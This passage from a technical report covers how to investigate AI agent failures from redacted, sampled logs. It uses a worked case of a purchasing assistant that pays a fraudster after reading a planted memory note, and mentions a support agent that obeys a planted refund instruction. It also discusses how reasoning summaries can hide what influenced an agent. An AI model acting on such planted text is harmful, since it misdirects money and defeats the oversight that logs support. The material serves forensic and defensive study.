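| Masked by Presidio | 184 | 235 | 202 |
| Metadata only | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| Comparison facts | 210 | 0 | 0 |
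| Pseudonyms, new for each run | 210 | 0 | 0 |

A program that changed nothing would have scored 20 in the first column, because some faults left the output correct anyway.

In one run, the workflow should have delivered 64 records belonging to customer A, but a bad filter selected 16 belonging to customer B. Comparing the requested customer with the owner of the records reveals this fault. Deleting the identity fields removes one or both of these values, and masking replaces both with the same kind of placeholder. With either method, the diagnostic program detected none of the 60 faults that involved the wrong customer's records.

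Neither method protected the customers well. Both left customer A's email address, in encoded form, in a notification elsewhere in the trace. The right customer was easier to identify after masking by pattern than with no redaction. The unredacted traces also contained the identifiers of neighbouring customers, so the matching program often produced a tie. Masking removed many of those competing identifiers but left the encoded address, which pointed to one person.

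From metadata alone, the program detected 115 of 120 structural faults, such as an incomplete scan of a table, because they were visible in the counts and settings. An investigator looking for a crashed step or a truncated file may therefore not need the text. However, a payment to the wrong account resembles the wrong-customer faults, which metadata did not reveal.

Masking can also be harmless for some questions. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) tests a method for working out which agent in a group wrote which part of a transcript. Replacing names, emails and phone numbers with placeholders hardly changed its accuracy, apart from small drops in two of the nine set-ups. This is to be expected, since the method doesn't depend on the masked values. Masking matters more when the answer does depend on them, as when an investigator needs to know who received a payment.

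### Pseudonyms and comparison facts

A pseudonym replaces an identifying value with a consistent stand-in. Xu and colleagues' diagnostic program only had to check whether the requested customer owned the records, and two different pseudonyms were enough to show a mismatch. The other successful export used comparison facts, statements such as "none of these records belong to the requested customer" that the exporter works out from the original trace.

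The original diagnostic program had an advantage because its rules used the same kinds of comparison that the exporter supplied. The researchers therefore tried a second, independently written program on 42 other faulty runs. It succeeded on all 42 with pseudonyms and on 39 with comparison facts. In two of the three failures, the fault came from the setting for a file's column separator, which the comparison facts left out. Comparison facts work only if the exporter has anticipated what the investigator will need to compare, whereas pseudonyms let the investigator decide that later.

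The perfect privacy scores come from test data with the same identifier formats that Xu and colleagues wrote their pseudonym software to handle. Real data with unfamiliar formats would probably leak more.

Whether a pseudonym stays the same across runs matters for agents with memory. If each run assigns new pseudonyms, the fraudster's account might be [ACCOUNT_2] in the payment trace and [ACCOUNT_1] in the trace of the earlier memory write, and an investigator couldn't connect them. A permanent pseudonym would connect them, but it would also let anyone with access to the logs follow one customer from run to run. Xu and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple dictionary of replacement tokens. In all three workflows, a program that read the tokens distinguished, without error, pairs of traces that shared a customer and input data from pairs that did not.

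To assign pseudonyms consistently, the software must also recognise the same value in different forms. In *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the software turns "Andre Kowalczyk" into [PERSON_1] and a later "Andre" into [PERSON_2], although they are the same man. An account number written with spaces in one place and without them in another could also get two pseudonyms, and an investigator could then mistake the change in formatting for a change of account.

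### Keyed hashes

A hash function turns a value into a fixed-length string that doesn't reveal the value directly. An ordinary hash can't protect eight-digit account numbers, because a typical computer can hash all 100 million possibilities in minutes and find the match. A keyed hash mixes in a secret key, so nobody without the key can carry out this search.

A keyed hash can serve as a pseudonym because equal values give equal hashes, as long as the key stays the same and the software removes spaces and punctuation before hashing. Somebody with the key can also check whether a known value appears in the traces. If the police report a fraudster's account number six months later, the operator can hash it and search every stored trace for the result, without having kept a table of real account numbers.

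Hashes don't show how similar the original values were, so the hash of 20481937 looks nothing like the hash of 20481973. But someone who knows the correct number can hash the likely errors and look for a match. There are 28 ways to swap two of its eight digits and 72 ways to get one digit wrong, so testing all 100 is quick.

The key holder can also test innocent people's account numbers, so the key needs as much protection as the numbers. If the operator destroys the key, matching within the old logs still works, but nobody can test a new value.

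### The invoice case under redaction

Suppose the supplier's real account is 20481937, and the operator replaces account numbers with a type label and removes the text of documents. The trace of the payment run shows a memory lookup that returned one note, a model call with 6,140 input tokens, a payment request to [BANK_ACCOUNT] and a successful reply. An investigator can't tell from this trace whether the model swapped two digits of the account number or followed a planted note. The planted text would have changed the token count slightly, but nobody knows what the count should have been.

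The bank's ledger helps because it still contains the real number. If the money went to 20481973, a miscopied number is by far the most likely explanation, since a fraudster would rarely own an account that is one swap away from the supplier's. If it went to 66120854, the number came from somewhere else. The source could have been a planted note, a forged invoice or another supplier's genuine details, or the model could have made the number up, and investigators can't tell which from the redacted trace.

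A keyed hash of each account number in the context would help show where the wrong number came from. The investigator hashes 66120854 and looks for the result in the inputs to the model call. If it appears in the memory note, the wrong number was in the context before the model wrote the payment request. The investigator can then search older traces for the same hash to find the run that saved the note, provided the sampler kept that run. If the hash appears nowhere in the inputs, the model probably produced the number itself, or the number was in a form that the redaction software did not recognise.

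A match doesn't prove that anybody planted the note, because a clerk could have saved an outdated account number in good faith. The document's source and version would help the investigator tell which happened. If the trace records that the context included version 1 of a note saved from an outside email, the investigator can fetch and read the note, even though the trace contains none of its text.

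This fails if somebody has already deleted the note, which is a natural reaction to discovering a fraud. An operator can guard against this by recording a keyed hash of the whole document alongside its identifier. If a copy turns up in a backup or in the clerk's inbox, the investigator can then check whether it is identical to the version the assistant loaded. By default, OpenTelemetry records neither the hash nor the identifier.

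Redaction does less damage to the evidence of a control failure, because a configuration history contains little personal data apart from names. But the names can matter. If both names in an approval record are replaced with [PERSON], an investigator can't tell whether the clerk who requested a payment also approved it. Giving each person a consistent pseudonym would preserve that information without revealing anyone's name.

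### How often automatic detectors are wrong

Masks, pseudonyms and hashes all depend on software to find the sensitive values in free text, and the reported accuracy of that software varies widely. Presidio, an open-source detector originally from Microsoft, caught 100% of the personal data in one 2026 test and 7% of the most sensitive data in another.

The perfect score comes from Yashwant and colleagues, who tested 100 invented English résumés with a single layout. They had added their own patterns for addresses and dates of birth, plus a rule that masks the applicant's name. Under the same conditions, a design that relied on patterns and the applicant's known name caught 88.9% of the values. It missed all 100 names listed as references, because names have no fixed format and the system had not been given these names in advance.

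The 7% comes from *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), which used invented records in 25 languages with 51 types of personal data. Two general-purpose language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 74% and 77% of the data in its most sensitive group, which includes health, religion and criminal offences. The boundaries of this group are uncertain, because human annotators' agreement on how sensitive a value was came only a quarter of the way from chance to perfect. Even so, 7% would be unacceptable however the categories were drawn. Real agent logs mix emails, database rows and several languages, so an operator should expect them to be much harder to redact than a tidy résumé.

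False alarms, in which a filter redacts text that isn't personal data, can destroy evidence. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) re-examines tutoring messages that a company had already redacted. Of 4,648 redacted messages, 64.87% contained at least one false alarm. More than 93% of the supposed phone numbers and 99% of the supposed driving licence numbers were false alarms, presumably because mathematics lessons are full of digits. The same system missed personal data, mostly names, in 201 messages. Invoices are also full of digits, so a filter like this would mask order numbers and amounts that an investigator needs.

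Reducing a detector's false alarms can make it miss more personal data, and vice versa. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, adjusted each detector so that it wrongly flagged a given type of data in at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. On a multilingual test set, their own Cisco detector then recognised 97.6% of messages containing credit card numbers, while detectors from NVIDIA and Fastino recognised 68.5% and 56.8%. These figures use Hsu and Berlin's own labels. All three scores were lower under the test set's original labels, but the order was the same. They had no comparable test for bank account numbers, the type that matters in the invoice case.

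They also found that detectors often detect a number but mislabel its type. In one German sentence, NVIDIA's detector labelled a credit card number as a tax number and Fastino's labelled it as a phone number. If the purchasing assistant's filter made this mistake in the invoice but not in the payment request, the trace would show [PHONE_NUMBER_1] going in and [BANK_ACCOUNT_1] coming out. The investigator would wrongly conclude that the model had used a different number. Hashing the digits without regard to type avoids this problem.

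All these rates depend on the accuracy of the test labels. When OpenAI (2026) reviewed apparent mistakes by its Privacy Filter detector, it found that many were errors in the labels, which had either missed personal data or marked harmless text as personal. Small differences in these rates are therefore weak evidence that one detector is better than another.

### Redacting at writing or at reading

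Detector errors matter most when nobody can correct them. *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends redacting personal data before a log reaches storage, and calls this "the only reliable place to do it" because everybody who opens a log has access to the personal data in it. It recommends using Amazon's own filter.

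Redacting logs before they are stored reduces exposure, because data that an operator never stored can't leak from its backups, its search index or an engineer's laptop. But any text the filter removes by mistake is lost permanently. AWS advises operators to put important audit logs in storage that nobody can alter. If the filter misses a name, that name can't be removed from such storage until the retention period ends.

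Redaction at reading keeps the original and masks it each time somebody opens it. The operator can improve the detector and run it again, reveal one value to one investigator, or answer a new question long after the incident, such as whether two numbers matched. But anybody who breaks into the store, or whose account has the wrong permissions, can read all the originals.

Yashwant and colleagues suggest redacting even earlier, before the text reaches the model. The model works with placeholders, and ordinary software puts the real values back into its output. This is very useful for logging because the redacted record is exactly what the model received, so an investigator can replay it. It would also prevent the digit swap, because a model that writes [ACCOUNT_1] has no digits to miscopy. The model could still choose the wrong placeholder, and a planted instruction would be just as effective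 as before. Yashwant and colleagues have not yet tested whether placeholders make the model's answers worse.

### Reasoning text that providers withhold

Operators can't log text they never receive. OpenAI has withheld the raw chain of thought of its reasoning models since it introduced them in 2024, offering summaries instead. Anthropic began returning summarised reasoning with its Claude 4 models in 2025. Both companies have also offered the reasoning in encrypted form, which developers can send back to the model on the next call but can't read.

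A summary is newly generated text, and it can lose the detail that matters. The purchasing assistant's reasoning might have included "the saved note gives a new account for this supplier", while the summary recorded only that the assistant had checked the supplier's details. Raw reasoning that omits the note is weak evidence that the note played no part, and a summary that omits it is even weaker evidence. The "decision rationale" that AWS includes in its standard log format has a similar weakness if the agent writes it specially for the log.

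The encrypted version might help in a serious case, but only the model provider can decrypt it, and the provider has an interest in whether the model is found to be at fault.

Companies may also want to hide their agents' methods from competitors. *RedAct* (2026) describes software that rewrites traces before publication so that others can't copy an agent's skills. The rewritten traces kept 91.0% to 96.6% of the final answers, tool names and similar audit evidence. But the software inserts watermarks, which slightly increased the number of tool calls in the traces. An investigator who received only the rewritten version could mistake an inserted step for something the agent did.

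### Whether sealed originals would be enough

There are strong reasons to redact agent transcripts. A store of them is an attractive target because it combines what the agent gathered from many separate systems. Much of the data concerns people who never used the agent or gave consent, such as the references listed in a résumé or a supplier's staff copied into an email. Most of it will never be relevant to an incident. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) calls for limits on what the data can be used for and who can access it, and for a way to extract the minimum evidence that a dispute requires.

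Sealed originals are an attempt to meet both needs. The operator writes a redacted log for everyday use and encrypts the full text in a separate store. The keys are held elsewhere, and the system records every use of them. OpenTelemetry recommends a basic version for production systems, with the content in external storage under separate access controls and a reference to it on the span. Under its conventions, the software should also hand over the content for storage even when the sampler drops the trace. An operator that files each text under its trace identifier could therefore still find the text of a run whose spans are gone.

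Encryption answers the objection about theft fairly well, because a thief who copies the store gets unreadable files, provided the keys aren't on the same system. Investigators also don't need a perfect detector, because encryption covers the whole text without having to recognise anything in it. If each run has its own key, the operator can decrypt two runs and leave the other 100,000 from that day encrypted. Keyed hashes in the everyday log would identify which two to decrypt.

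The everyday log can still reveal people's identities. Xu and colleagues imagined an attacker who already knew how many records each customer had. This attacker identified the customer from the row counts alone in 97 of 240 runs, whichever redacted version they saw. Removing some of the counters from the version with comparison facts stopped the attack, and the original diagnostic program still repaired as many faults as before.

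Sealing doesn't help a customer who wants the operator to keep no copy, and a court can order an operator to unlock what it holds. Where the law requires deletion, destroying the key makes the text unreadable, but it also prevents any later investigation. Restricted access also slows investigators, as Anthropic's engineers found in 2025 when privacy controls delayed their diagnosis of a fault. A record of who opened a file can deter casual browsing, but it doesn't show what that person did with the contents.

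The more serious problem arises when organisational controls fail. If somebody at the company switched off payment approvals, the company may have a motive to leave the files unopened or lose the keys. Each key could be split between the company and an outside party so that neither could open a file alone. This would stop the company from reading the files in secret, but not from withholding its half. The outside party would therefore need a complete spare key, and customers would then have to trust that party too.

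## Testing for a one-off error, poisoned context or a control failure

Suppose the purchasing assistant's operator kept sealed originals, and an investigator has decrypted the transcript of the payment run. The context contains the fraudster's note, and the payment request contains the fraudster's account number. This doesn't prove that the note caused the payment. The same number might also appear in a forged invoice, in which case the assistant would have paid the fraudster even without the note. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence just by reading a finished transcript. Before blaming an item in an agent's history, an investigator should restore the agent to an earlier point, change only that item and let the agent continue.

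For the wrong payment, the procedure has four steps:

1. Recover the exact context that the model received before it settled on an account number.
2. Run the same model on that context many times and count how often it requests a wrong account.
3. Remove or replace suspect passages and run the model again.
4. Compare the settings, approvals and alert responses on the day with what the company intended.

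### Recovering the context

*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes what a system that answers questions from retrieved documents has to log for such a test. For each request, Cui and Liu's system stores the retrieved passages, their positions in the prompt, the complete prompt and the model's output. After a bad answer, the investigator has to search only the few passages the model received, not the whole document store.

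An operator without such a log has to reassemble the context from pieces, but can check the result against the token count in the trace. If the trace records 6,140 input tokens and the reassembled context comes to 5,981, 159 tokens are missing, which is enough for a planted paragraph.

The investigator also has to choose where the replay starts. Suppose the assistant read the note in its first model call and wrote a plan containing the new account number, then wrote the payment request in its second call. If the investigator removes the note but replays only the second call, the plan still contains the number, so nearly every replay still fails and the note wrongly appears harmless.

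Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) gives a similar example. A customer-support agent reads a message with a planted instruction to issue a refund, decides to obey it, and calls the refund tool. The tool call only carries out the decision made in the step before. To find the step where the decision was made, Shah redraws each step many times, lets the agent continue, and measures how often the outcome changes. Redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it, so even an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a redraw makes a statistically clear difference. If redrawing the assistant's first call avoids the wrong payment in 5 runs out of 50, and redrawing the second never avoids it, the investigator should start from the first.

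The replays must not move real money, so the investigator replaces the bank with a program that returns recorded or simulated replies.

### The removal test

The table gives invented results for the invoice case.

| Context given to the model | Replays that requested a wrong account |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 45 of 50 |
| Saved document removed | 1 of 50 |
| Saved document replaced with a harmless note of the same length | 1 of 50 |

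The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 79% to 96% with the document and 0.4% to 10.5% without it. These ranges are so far apart that the document is almost certainly responsible. Even ten replays of each version would probably have been enough to show this.

The investigator should also check which wrong account each failed replay requested. If all 45 failures with the document used the fraudster's 66120854, and the single failure without it used 20481973, the model probably swapped two digits of the supplier's number in that one run. If the single failure also used 66120854, the context probably contains another copy of the fraudster's number.

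The third row of the table is needed because removing a document also shortens the context, which could itself change the output. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend substituting harmless text of equal length. They also recommend keeping the text identical but changing its apparent source. They cite an experiment that moved wrong claims between the model's own reasoning and text from a user, tool or memory, which changed how often models explicitly corrected the claims by 23 to 93 percentage points. An investigator may therefore get a misleading failure rate by pasting the saved note into the clerk's message when the scaffold had put it in the memory section.

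Investigators also need a comparison because agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt without any change. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) restores a failed run to the point before a chosen step, replaces one action and lets the agent continue five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action and subtracts that success rate from the first. Without this control, an investigator could make an edit that has no effect, see the payment go to the right account and wrongly conclude that the edit fixed the error.

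If removing a document stops the failures, the investigator can narrow the search to part of it. Cui and Liu mask whole passages, then sentences, then phrases, and finally halve the phrase repeatedly. In their example, a system answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney because one of three retrieved passages makes that claim, and masking one sentence in that passage suppresses the error most strongly. In the invoice case, this method could isolate one planted line in an otherwise genuine supplier document. Cui and Liu warn that changing stored text can also change which passages the system retrieves. That change alone might make the wrong answer disappear, so the investigator should keep the retrieved passages fixed.

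The test can mislead if several texts were planted. Suppose two saved documents both contain the fraudster's number. Removing only one might still leave about 45 failures in 50, so neither would appear to be the cause. The failures would stop only if both were removed. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) deals with this by repeatedly retrieving and checking texts until none of the top results is poisoned.

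Removing passages also can't reveal that something was missing from the context. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) distinguishes between missing, degraded, buried and polluted information in an agent's context. Suppose the scaffold trimmed a long invoice and cut off the account number, so the model made one up. No passage caused the error, so the investigator has to add the missing text and replay the run. The fault is in the scaffold, which supplied an incomplete context, so this is neither a one-off model error nor a case of someone planting content.

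### When none of the replays fails

Now suppose the recorded context contains nothing suspicious, and all 50 replays request the right account. By the same calculation as for the 300 traces without failures, the investigator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on this context is no higher than 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%. (This is a one-sided limit. The two-sided method that Pakhomov and Nijkamp apply to a similar count would give 7.1%.)

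This result is consistent with a rare error. A model that swaps digits once in 10,000 payments would pass all 50 replays 99.5% of the time. The investigator would need about 30,000 replays for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At the $2 per million input tokens assumed earlier, the input for 30,000 replays of one call would cost about $370, but replaying a whole 30-call run that often would cost about $59,000.

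The result is also consistent with a record that is missing the planted text. In both cases the investigator gives the model a sound context, and the model behaves correctly. More replays can't resolve this, because they would all use the same incomplete context.

Suppose instead that 12 of the 50 replays fail and the context contains nothing planted. The model is then making the error often, perhaps because the layout of this supplier's invoices confuses it, in which case it will misdirect more payments. Canale and Soulis show that failures without an attacker can be quite repeatable. They collected 124 failed runs by small models in a simulated back office and had the agents attempt each task twice more. In 46 cases both new attempts succeeded, and in 78 at least one failed. They then restarted those 78 runs partway through, and in 62 of them the agent succeeded at most once in five tries.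 They had filled the tasks with traps, such as outdated policies and customers with the same name, so a smaller share of failures in ordinary payments would probably be repeatable.

### Why identical inputs give different outputs

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the serving software picks one. The temperature setting controls how strongly the software favours the most probable tokens. Some variation between replays is normal at temperatures above zero, because the choice is partly random. In practice, replays often differ even at zero, although they should be identical because the software always picks the most probable token.

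*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why the same request can produce different outputs. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The output for one request can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

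Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that fixed the order of additions regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a test workload that normally took 26 seconds took 42. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request needing this fixed order can cut the throughput of a whole batch by 56%, which may be why such software is used mostly for debugging and verification.

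A fixed random seed makes the random choices repeatable but doesn't remove the numerical differences, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tested thousands of fixed-seed completions from OpenAI's service and found that they still diverged at a small number of token positions.

Caching can also make an agent's output vary. Agents resend their context at every step, so servers save earlier computations and reuse them. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested the effect of this reuse on 80 tool-use tasks, with a fixed seed, temperature zero and one request at a time. Without reuse, repeated runs matched exactly. With reuse, a small Qwen model's run differed from the fully recomputed one in 37.4% of tasks, and in 82.5% when the model's weights were compressed to four bits. An exact copy of a request may therefore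 not reproduce the output, because the request doesn't include the state of the cache. On a set of mathematics problems, reuse changed some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net effect on accuracy.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that numerical noise has a significant effect on tokens with a probability between about 0.2 and 0.8, and a negligible effect near 0 or 1. Noise could therefore change which account number the model outputs if the one in the note and the one in the invoice had similar probabilities. It is unlikely to explain a swapped digit if the correct digit had a probability near 1.

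One successful replay is therefore weak evidence that a context is clean. If a planted note causes a failure only 30% of the time, a single replay will succeed 70% of the time, while 50 independent replays would almost certainly show some failures. The 5.8% limit assumes that the replays are independent, so the investigator should also spread them over busy and quiet hours. Fifty requests sent in the same minute run under similar server load and reuse the same cached computations.

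### What a faithful replay requires

Ezell and colleagues say that reconstructing an incident may require the same model version and runtime environment as in the original run. For the purchasing assistant, the investigator would need:

- **The model.** The provider may have updated or retired the version that made the payment. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI offers a "system fingerprint" with its responses to help developers track such changes. Even an openly available model can behave differently at another provider.
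- **The settings.** These include the temperature, the seed if there was one, and any limits on reasoning or output.
- **The tools.** The model needs the same tool descriptions and the same replies from each tool.
- **The memory.** The investigator needs the notes as they stood on the day of the payment, before anybody cleaned them up.

A model that the investigator runs is much easier to replay than one behind a provider's interface. Pakhomov and Nijkamp reproduced all 34 calls on a serving system they controlled, but none of four comparable calls to a hosted model. The hosted responses carried no fingerprint, so Pakhomov and Nijkamp couldn't rule out that the provider had ignored the seed. Sometimes investigators can't query the model at all, as with the main model in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026. A newer model is a poor substitute, because it may ignore a planted instruction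 that the old one followed.

Tools can also have hidden state that affects a replay. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 archived failures from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, by rerunning the recorded actions without calling a model. With the declared settings, 42 runs reproduced the printed outputs, database changes and test results. Resetting the random-number generator before every step raised this to 68. Most of the difference came from expiry times in login tokens. If the printed text is ignored, 66 runs matched with the declared settings and 70 with the resets. In four runs, the database contents differed even though the outputs and test results matched.

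Some differences between reconstructions appear only after further actions. In one case, two reconstructions agreed on every item that Liu and Lu checked. When the researchers then logged out and tried an earlier login token, it still worked in only one of them. An investigator who checks only that a replay ends with the same payment could miss such a difference.

Replays can agree with each other and still differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, and restored each state five times. The five copies always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and saving it removed every difference. The final result of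 the task was the same in every case, so an error like this might not affect where a payment goes. But in this experiment a fixed program chose the actions, and a language model might react differently to an unexpected tool failure.

An investigator can check the replay method on ordinary payments that were made the same day and have complete records. If it can't reproduce those, its results for the wrong payment deserve little trust.

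### Whether missing records favour "one-off model error"

If replays don't reproduce the wrong payment, the model may have made a rare error, or the records may be missing a note that misled it. An investigator who blames the model whenever nothing else turns up will therefore blame it more often as the records get worse. Gaps in the records can hide a planted note, a changed setting or an ignored alert, but the wrong payment remains visible, and the model wrote the request for it.

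Suppose planted text caused 30 of 100 wrong payments and one-off errors caused the other 70. If the records preserve the planted text in only 20% of the poisoned cases, the investigator finds 6 of them and attributes the other 94 payments to one-off errors, which is wrong in 24 cases. Each of those 94 payments still has a 26% probability of poisoning, only slightly below the initial 30%. If the records preserved the planted text in 95% of the poisoned cases, finding no planted text would reduce the probability to about 2%.

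Planted text may also be less likely to survive than ordinary text, because both the fraudster and the staff who discover the fraud have reasons to delete it.

The argument fails if another record supplies the missing evidence. The company's mail archive may still contain the email that delivered the document, and the document system may keep old versions. The bank may know that the account doesn't belong to the paper supplier and that other companies have been tricked into paying it. Swapped digits in the bank's ledger would still point to a model error.

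Investigators can also add a note recovered from the mail archive to the reassembled context and run the replays again. If 45 of 50 then fail, the note could have caused the payment, but the assistant may not have loaded it on the day. If the reassembled context was 159 tokens short of the original token count and the note is 159 tokens long, the assistant very probably loaded it.

Missing records can also bias an investigation towards other verdicts. An investigator who sees no approvals in a trace may assume that nobody approved the payment and wrongly blame the company's controls. If the configuration history is missing, a company can blame the fraudster's note and avoid questions about its own safeguards. The bias towards model error is strongest when the context is incomplete, no other copy exists, and the investigator treats model error as the default. An investigator who is willing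 to answer "undetermined" avoids this bias but will leave more cases unresolved.

### Why a control failure needs separate evidence

Replaying the model can't show that somebody switched off payment approvals. The model writes its request before the approval step, so it would name the wrong account in 45 of 50 replays whether approvals were on or off.

The investigator has to compare the approval setting at the time of the payment with the company's written rule, and find out who authorised the setting. Suppose the payment was for $4,800 and the system required approval only above $5,000. If the finance director had set that limit after a review, the safeguard worked as intended. If an engineer had raised it from $500 without telling anyone, to clear a backlog, it was a control failure.

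To test the approval step, the investigator can restore the intended setting, replay the recorded payment request through the scaffold with a simulated bank, and check whether the scaffold holds the payment for review. The step is ordinary code that normally gives the same result every time, so one or two runs are enough.

It is harder to know whether a person would have rejected the payment. The company could mix the request with 20 ordinary ones and show them to clerks who don't know about the case. If 6 out of 10 clerks reject it, the approval step would probably have stopped the payment. But clerks may check requests more carefully in a test than on a busy afternoon at the end of the month.

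The investigator has to make these checks even if the replays and a complete context support a rare digit swap, because a control failure can occur alongside a one-off error or poisoned context.

When a loss happens only if two causes are both present, testing each one separately can exaggerate their effects. If a working approval step would certainly have caught the fraudster's payment, removing the note prevents nearly all such losses and restoring approvals prevents all of them, so each cause seems responsible for almost the whole loss. Shah simulated a process that went wrong only if two steps both failed, and found that the effects measured by testing one step at a time added up to more than the true total. Shah's alternative was the Shapley value, which averages what each step adds across all combinations of the other steps. It gave the two steps almost equal shares, 0.44 and 0.45,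 and an irrelevant third step about zero. Dividing responsibility this way might help in a dispute over liability.

The table shows which verdicts remain open in the invoice case if one record is missing, no other source replaces it, and the other records are complete.

| Missing record | What the investigator can still establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Context of the payment run | Whether the safeguards stood as intended and whether staff ignored an alert | Whether the wrong number came from a model error or poisoned context |
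| Linked earlier trace, in which the assistant saved the document | That the document caused the wrong number, from the removal test | Whether an outsider planted it or a clerk saved wrong details by mistake, and whether a missing check let it into memory |
| Configuration history | Whether the wrong number came from the document or from the model | Whether somebody switched off approvals. Nobody can confirm a one-off model error, which requires safeguards that stood as intended |
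| Alert record | Where the number came from and whether the payment required approval | Whether staff ignored a warning, for example that the account name didn't match the supplier. A one-off model error again remains unconfirmed |

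## Experiments on diagnosing failures from incomplete records

The verdicts in the table above come from reasoning about one invented payment. Researchers have also measured how often diagnoses are right, using failures whose cause they knew because they had injected the fault or experts had labelled it. They gave the records to a diagnostic program or a language model and compared its answer with the known cause.

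The experiments on sampling use microservices, which are applications built from many small programs (services) that send each other requests. Most of the experiments on AI agents use complete transcripts. Hardly anyone has tested diagnosing an AI agent's failures from records that the operator has both sampled and redacted, which is what an investigator of the wrong payment would have to do.

### Finding a faulty service from sampled traces

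When Zhang and colleagues tested Hindsight in 2023, they mostly counted how many rare requests it captured, and it captured nearly all of them. Later researchers also checked whether the captured traces were enough to find the cause of a failure.

In *TraStrainer*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used 62 real incidents from 13 systems at the Chinese company Huawei, where engineers had labelled the causes. They also injected 56 faults, such as overloaded processors, slow networks and code errors, into two demonstration applications, a web shop and a train ticket service. They sampled the traces in several ways and gave each sample to three diagnostic programs, which rank the services by how likely each is to have caused the failure.

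With a random 1% of traces, the programs ranked the true cause first in 9% to 20% of cases. This rose to 19% to 31% with Sieve, a sampler that is more likely to keep unusual traces, and to 45% to 56% with the researchers' own sampler, TraStrainer. TraStrainer also monitors measurements such as processor load, and is more likely to keep traces that passed through whichever part of the system is behaving abnormally.

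Preferring unusual traces sometimes didn't help. When the samplers kept only 0.1% of traces, one program found the true cause in 10.7% of cases from a random sample and in 8.8% from Sieve's sample. The gap is about two cases, so it may be chance, but the researchers found a plausible reason for it. The samples were mostly abnormal traces, so the program couldn't learn from them what normal traffic looked like. The comparison doesn't include results for the complete set of traces, so it can't show how much any of the samplers reduced accuracy.

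*Mint* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, describes a system that splits each trace into a pattern shared with similar traces and the values particular to that trace. The system stores the pattern for every trace but the values for only some. The researchers injected 56 faults into the same two demonstration applications and limited each tracing system to 5% of the original data volume. The table averages the results over both applications and three diagnostic programs.

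| Tracing system | What it kept | True cause ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Head sampling | A random selection of traces | 18% |
| Tail sampling | Traces tagged as abnormal | 20% |
| Hindsight | Traces that fired a trigger | 24% |
| Sieve | Unusual traces | 29% |
| Mint | An outline of every trace and the details of some | 60% |

The most surprising result is that the diagnostic programs succeeded only 20% of the time with tail sampling, even though the team had tagged the abnormal requests in advance. This let the sampler select exactly the right requests, which no real operator can do. The programs flag a service when many failed requests and few successful ones passed through it, so they have little to compare if only failed requests are stored. Head sampling has the opposite problem because it keeps many normal traces and very few abnormal ones.

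Huang, Chen and colleagues also studied what engineers search for in practice. Over 30 days at Alibaba, which combined head and tail sampling, 27.17% of analysts' searches for a trace found nothing because the sampler had discarded it. On 25 March 2024, analysts needed particular requests from 21 March, and nobody could have known four days earlier which requests those would be. The failed searches may well include unusual cases that no sampling rule covered.

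Mint would have been of limited use in investigating the wrong payment. When it drops a trace's values, it stores an outline with placeholders instead of text and ranges instead of exact numbers. From that outline, much as from a heavily redacted record, an investigator could see that the assistant had loaded a note and called the payment tool, but not the note's contents or the account number.

The outline might also be wrong in places, because Mint records which traces fit which pattern in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that sometimes reports a match where there is none. The default probability of a false match is 1%. Such a match could in principle attach a step to a trace that never included it. An engineer looking for a slow database can tolerate that error, but it would be a problem in a dispute about who approved a payment.

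### When a small sample beats the full record

Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *Gleaner* that some diagnostic programs did better with 1% of the traces than with all of them. They injected 161 faults into the train ticket application and collected about 1.47 million traces. Their sampler, Gleaner, groups traces by the type of request and keeps a varied selection from each group. It gives priority to traces with errors and allots more of the sample to request types that have set off an alarm.

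With Gleaner's 1% sample, a program called ShapleyIQ ranked the true cause first in 56% of cases, compared with 41% with the complete data. A second program, Nezha, did so in 19% of cases with the sample and 11% with the complete data. A third did about equally well with both, because it relies on summary measurements that the researchers supplied separately.

The result mostly shows that repetitive normal traffic makes these diagnostic programs less accurate. It doesn't give an operator a reason to delete 99% of its traces, because anyone with the complete set can run Gleaner on it and give the sample to the diagnostic program, while deleted traces can't be recovered.

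The advantage also depended heavily on alarms. When the researchers switched off Gleaner's use of alarms, ShapleyIQ scored 42% and Nezha 12%, practically the same as with the complete data, even with a hundredth of the traces. No alarm went off in the invoice case, so the higher scores obtained with alarms don't apply to it. Keeping only the most anomalous traces, which is roughly what a rule for errors and slow requests does, reduced the scores to 35% and 3%.

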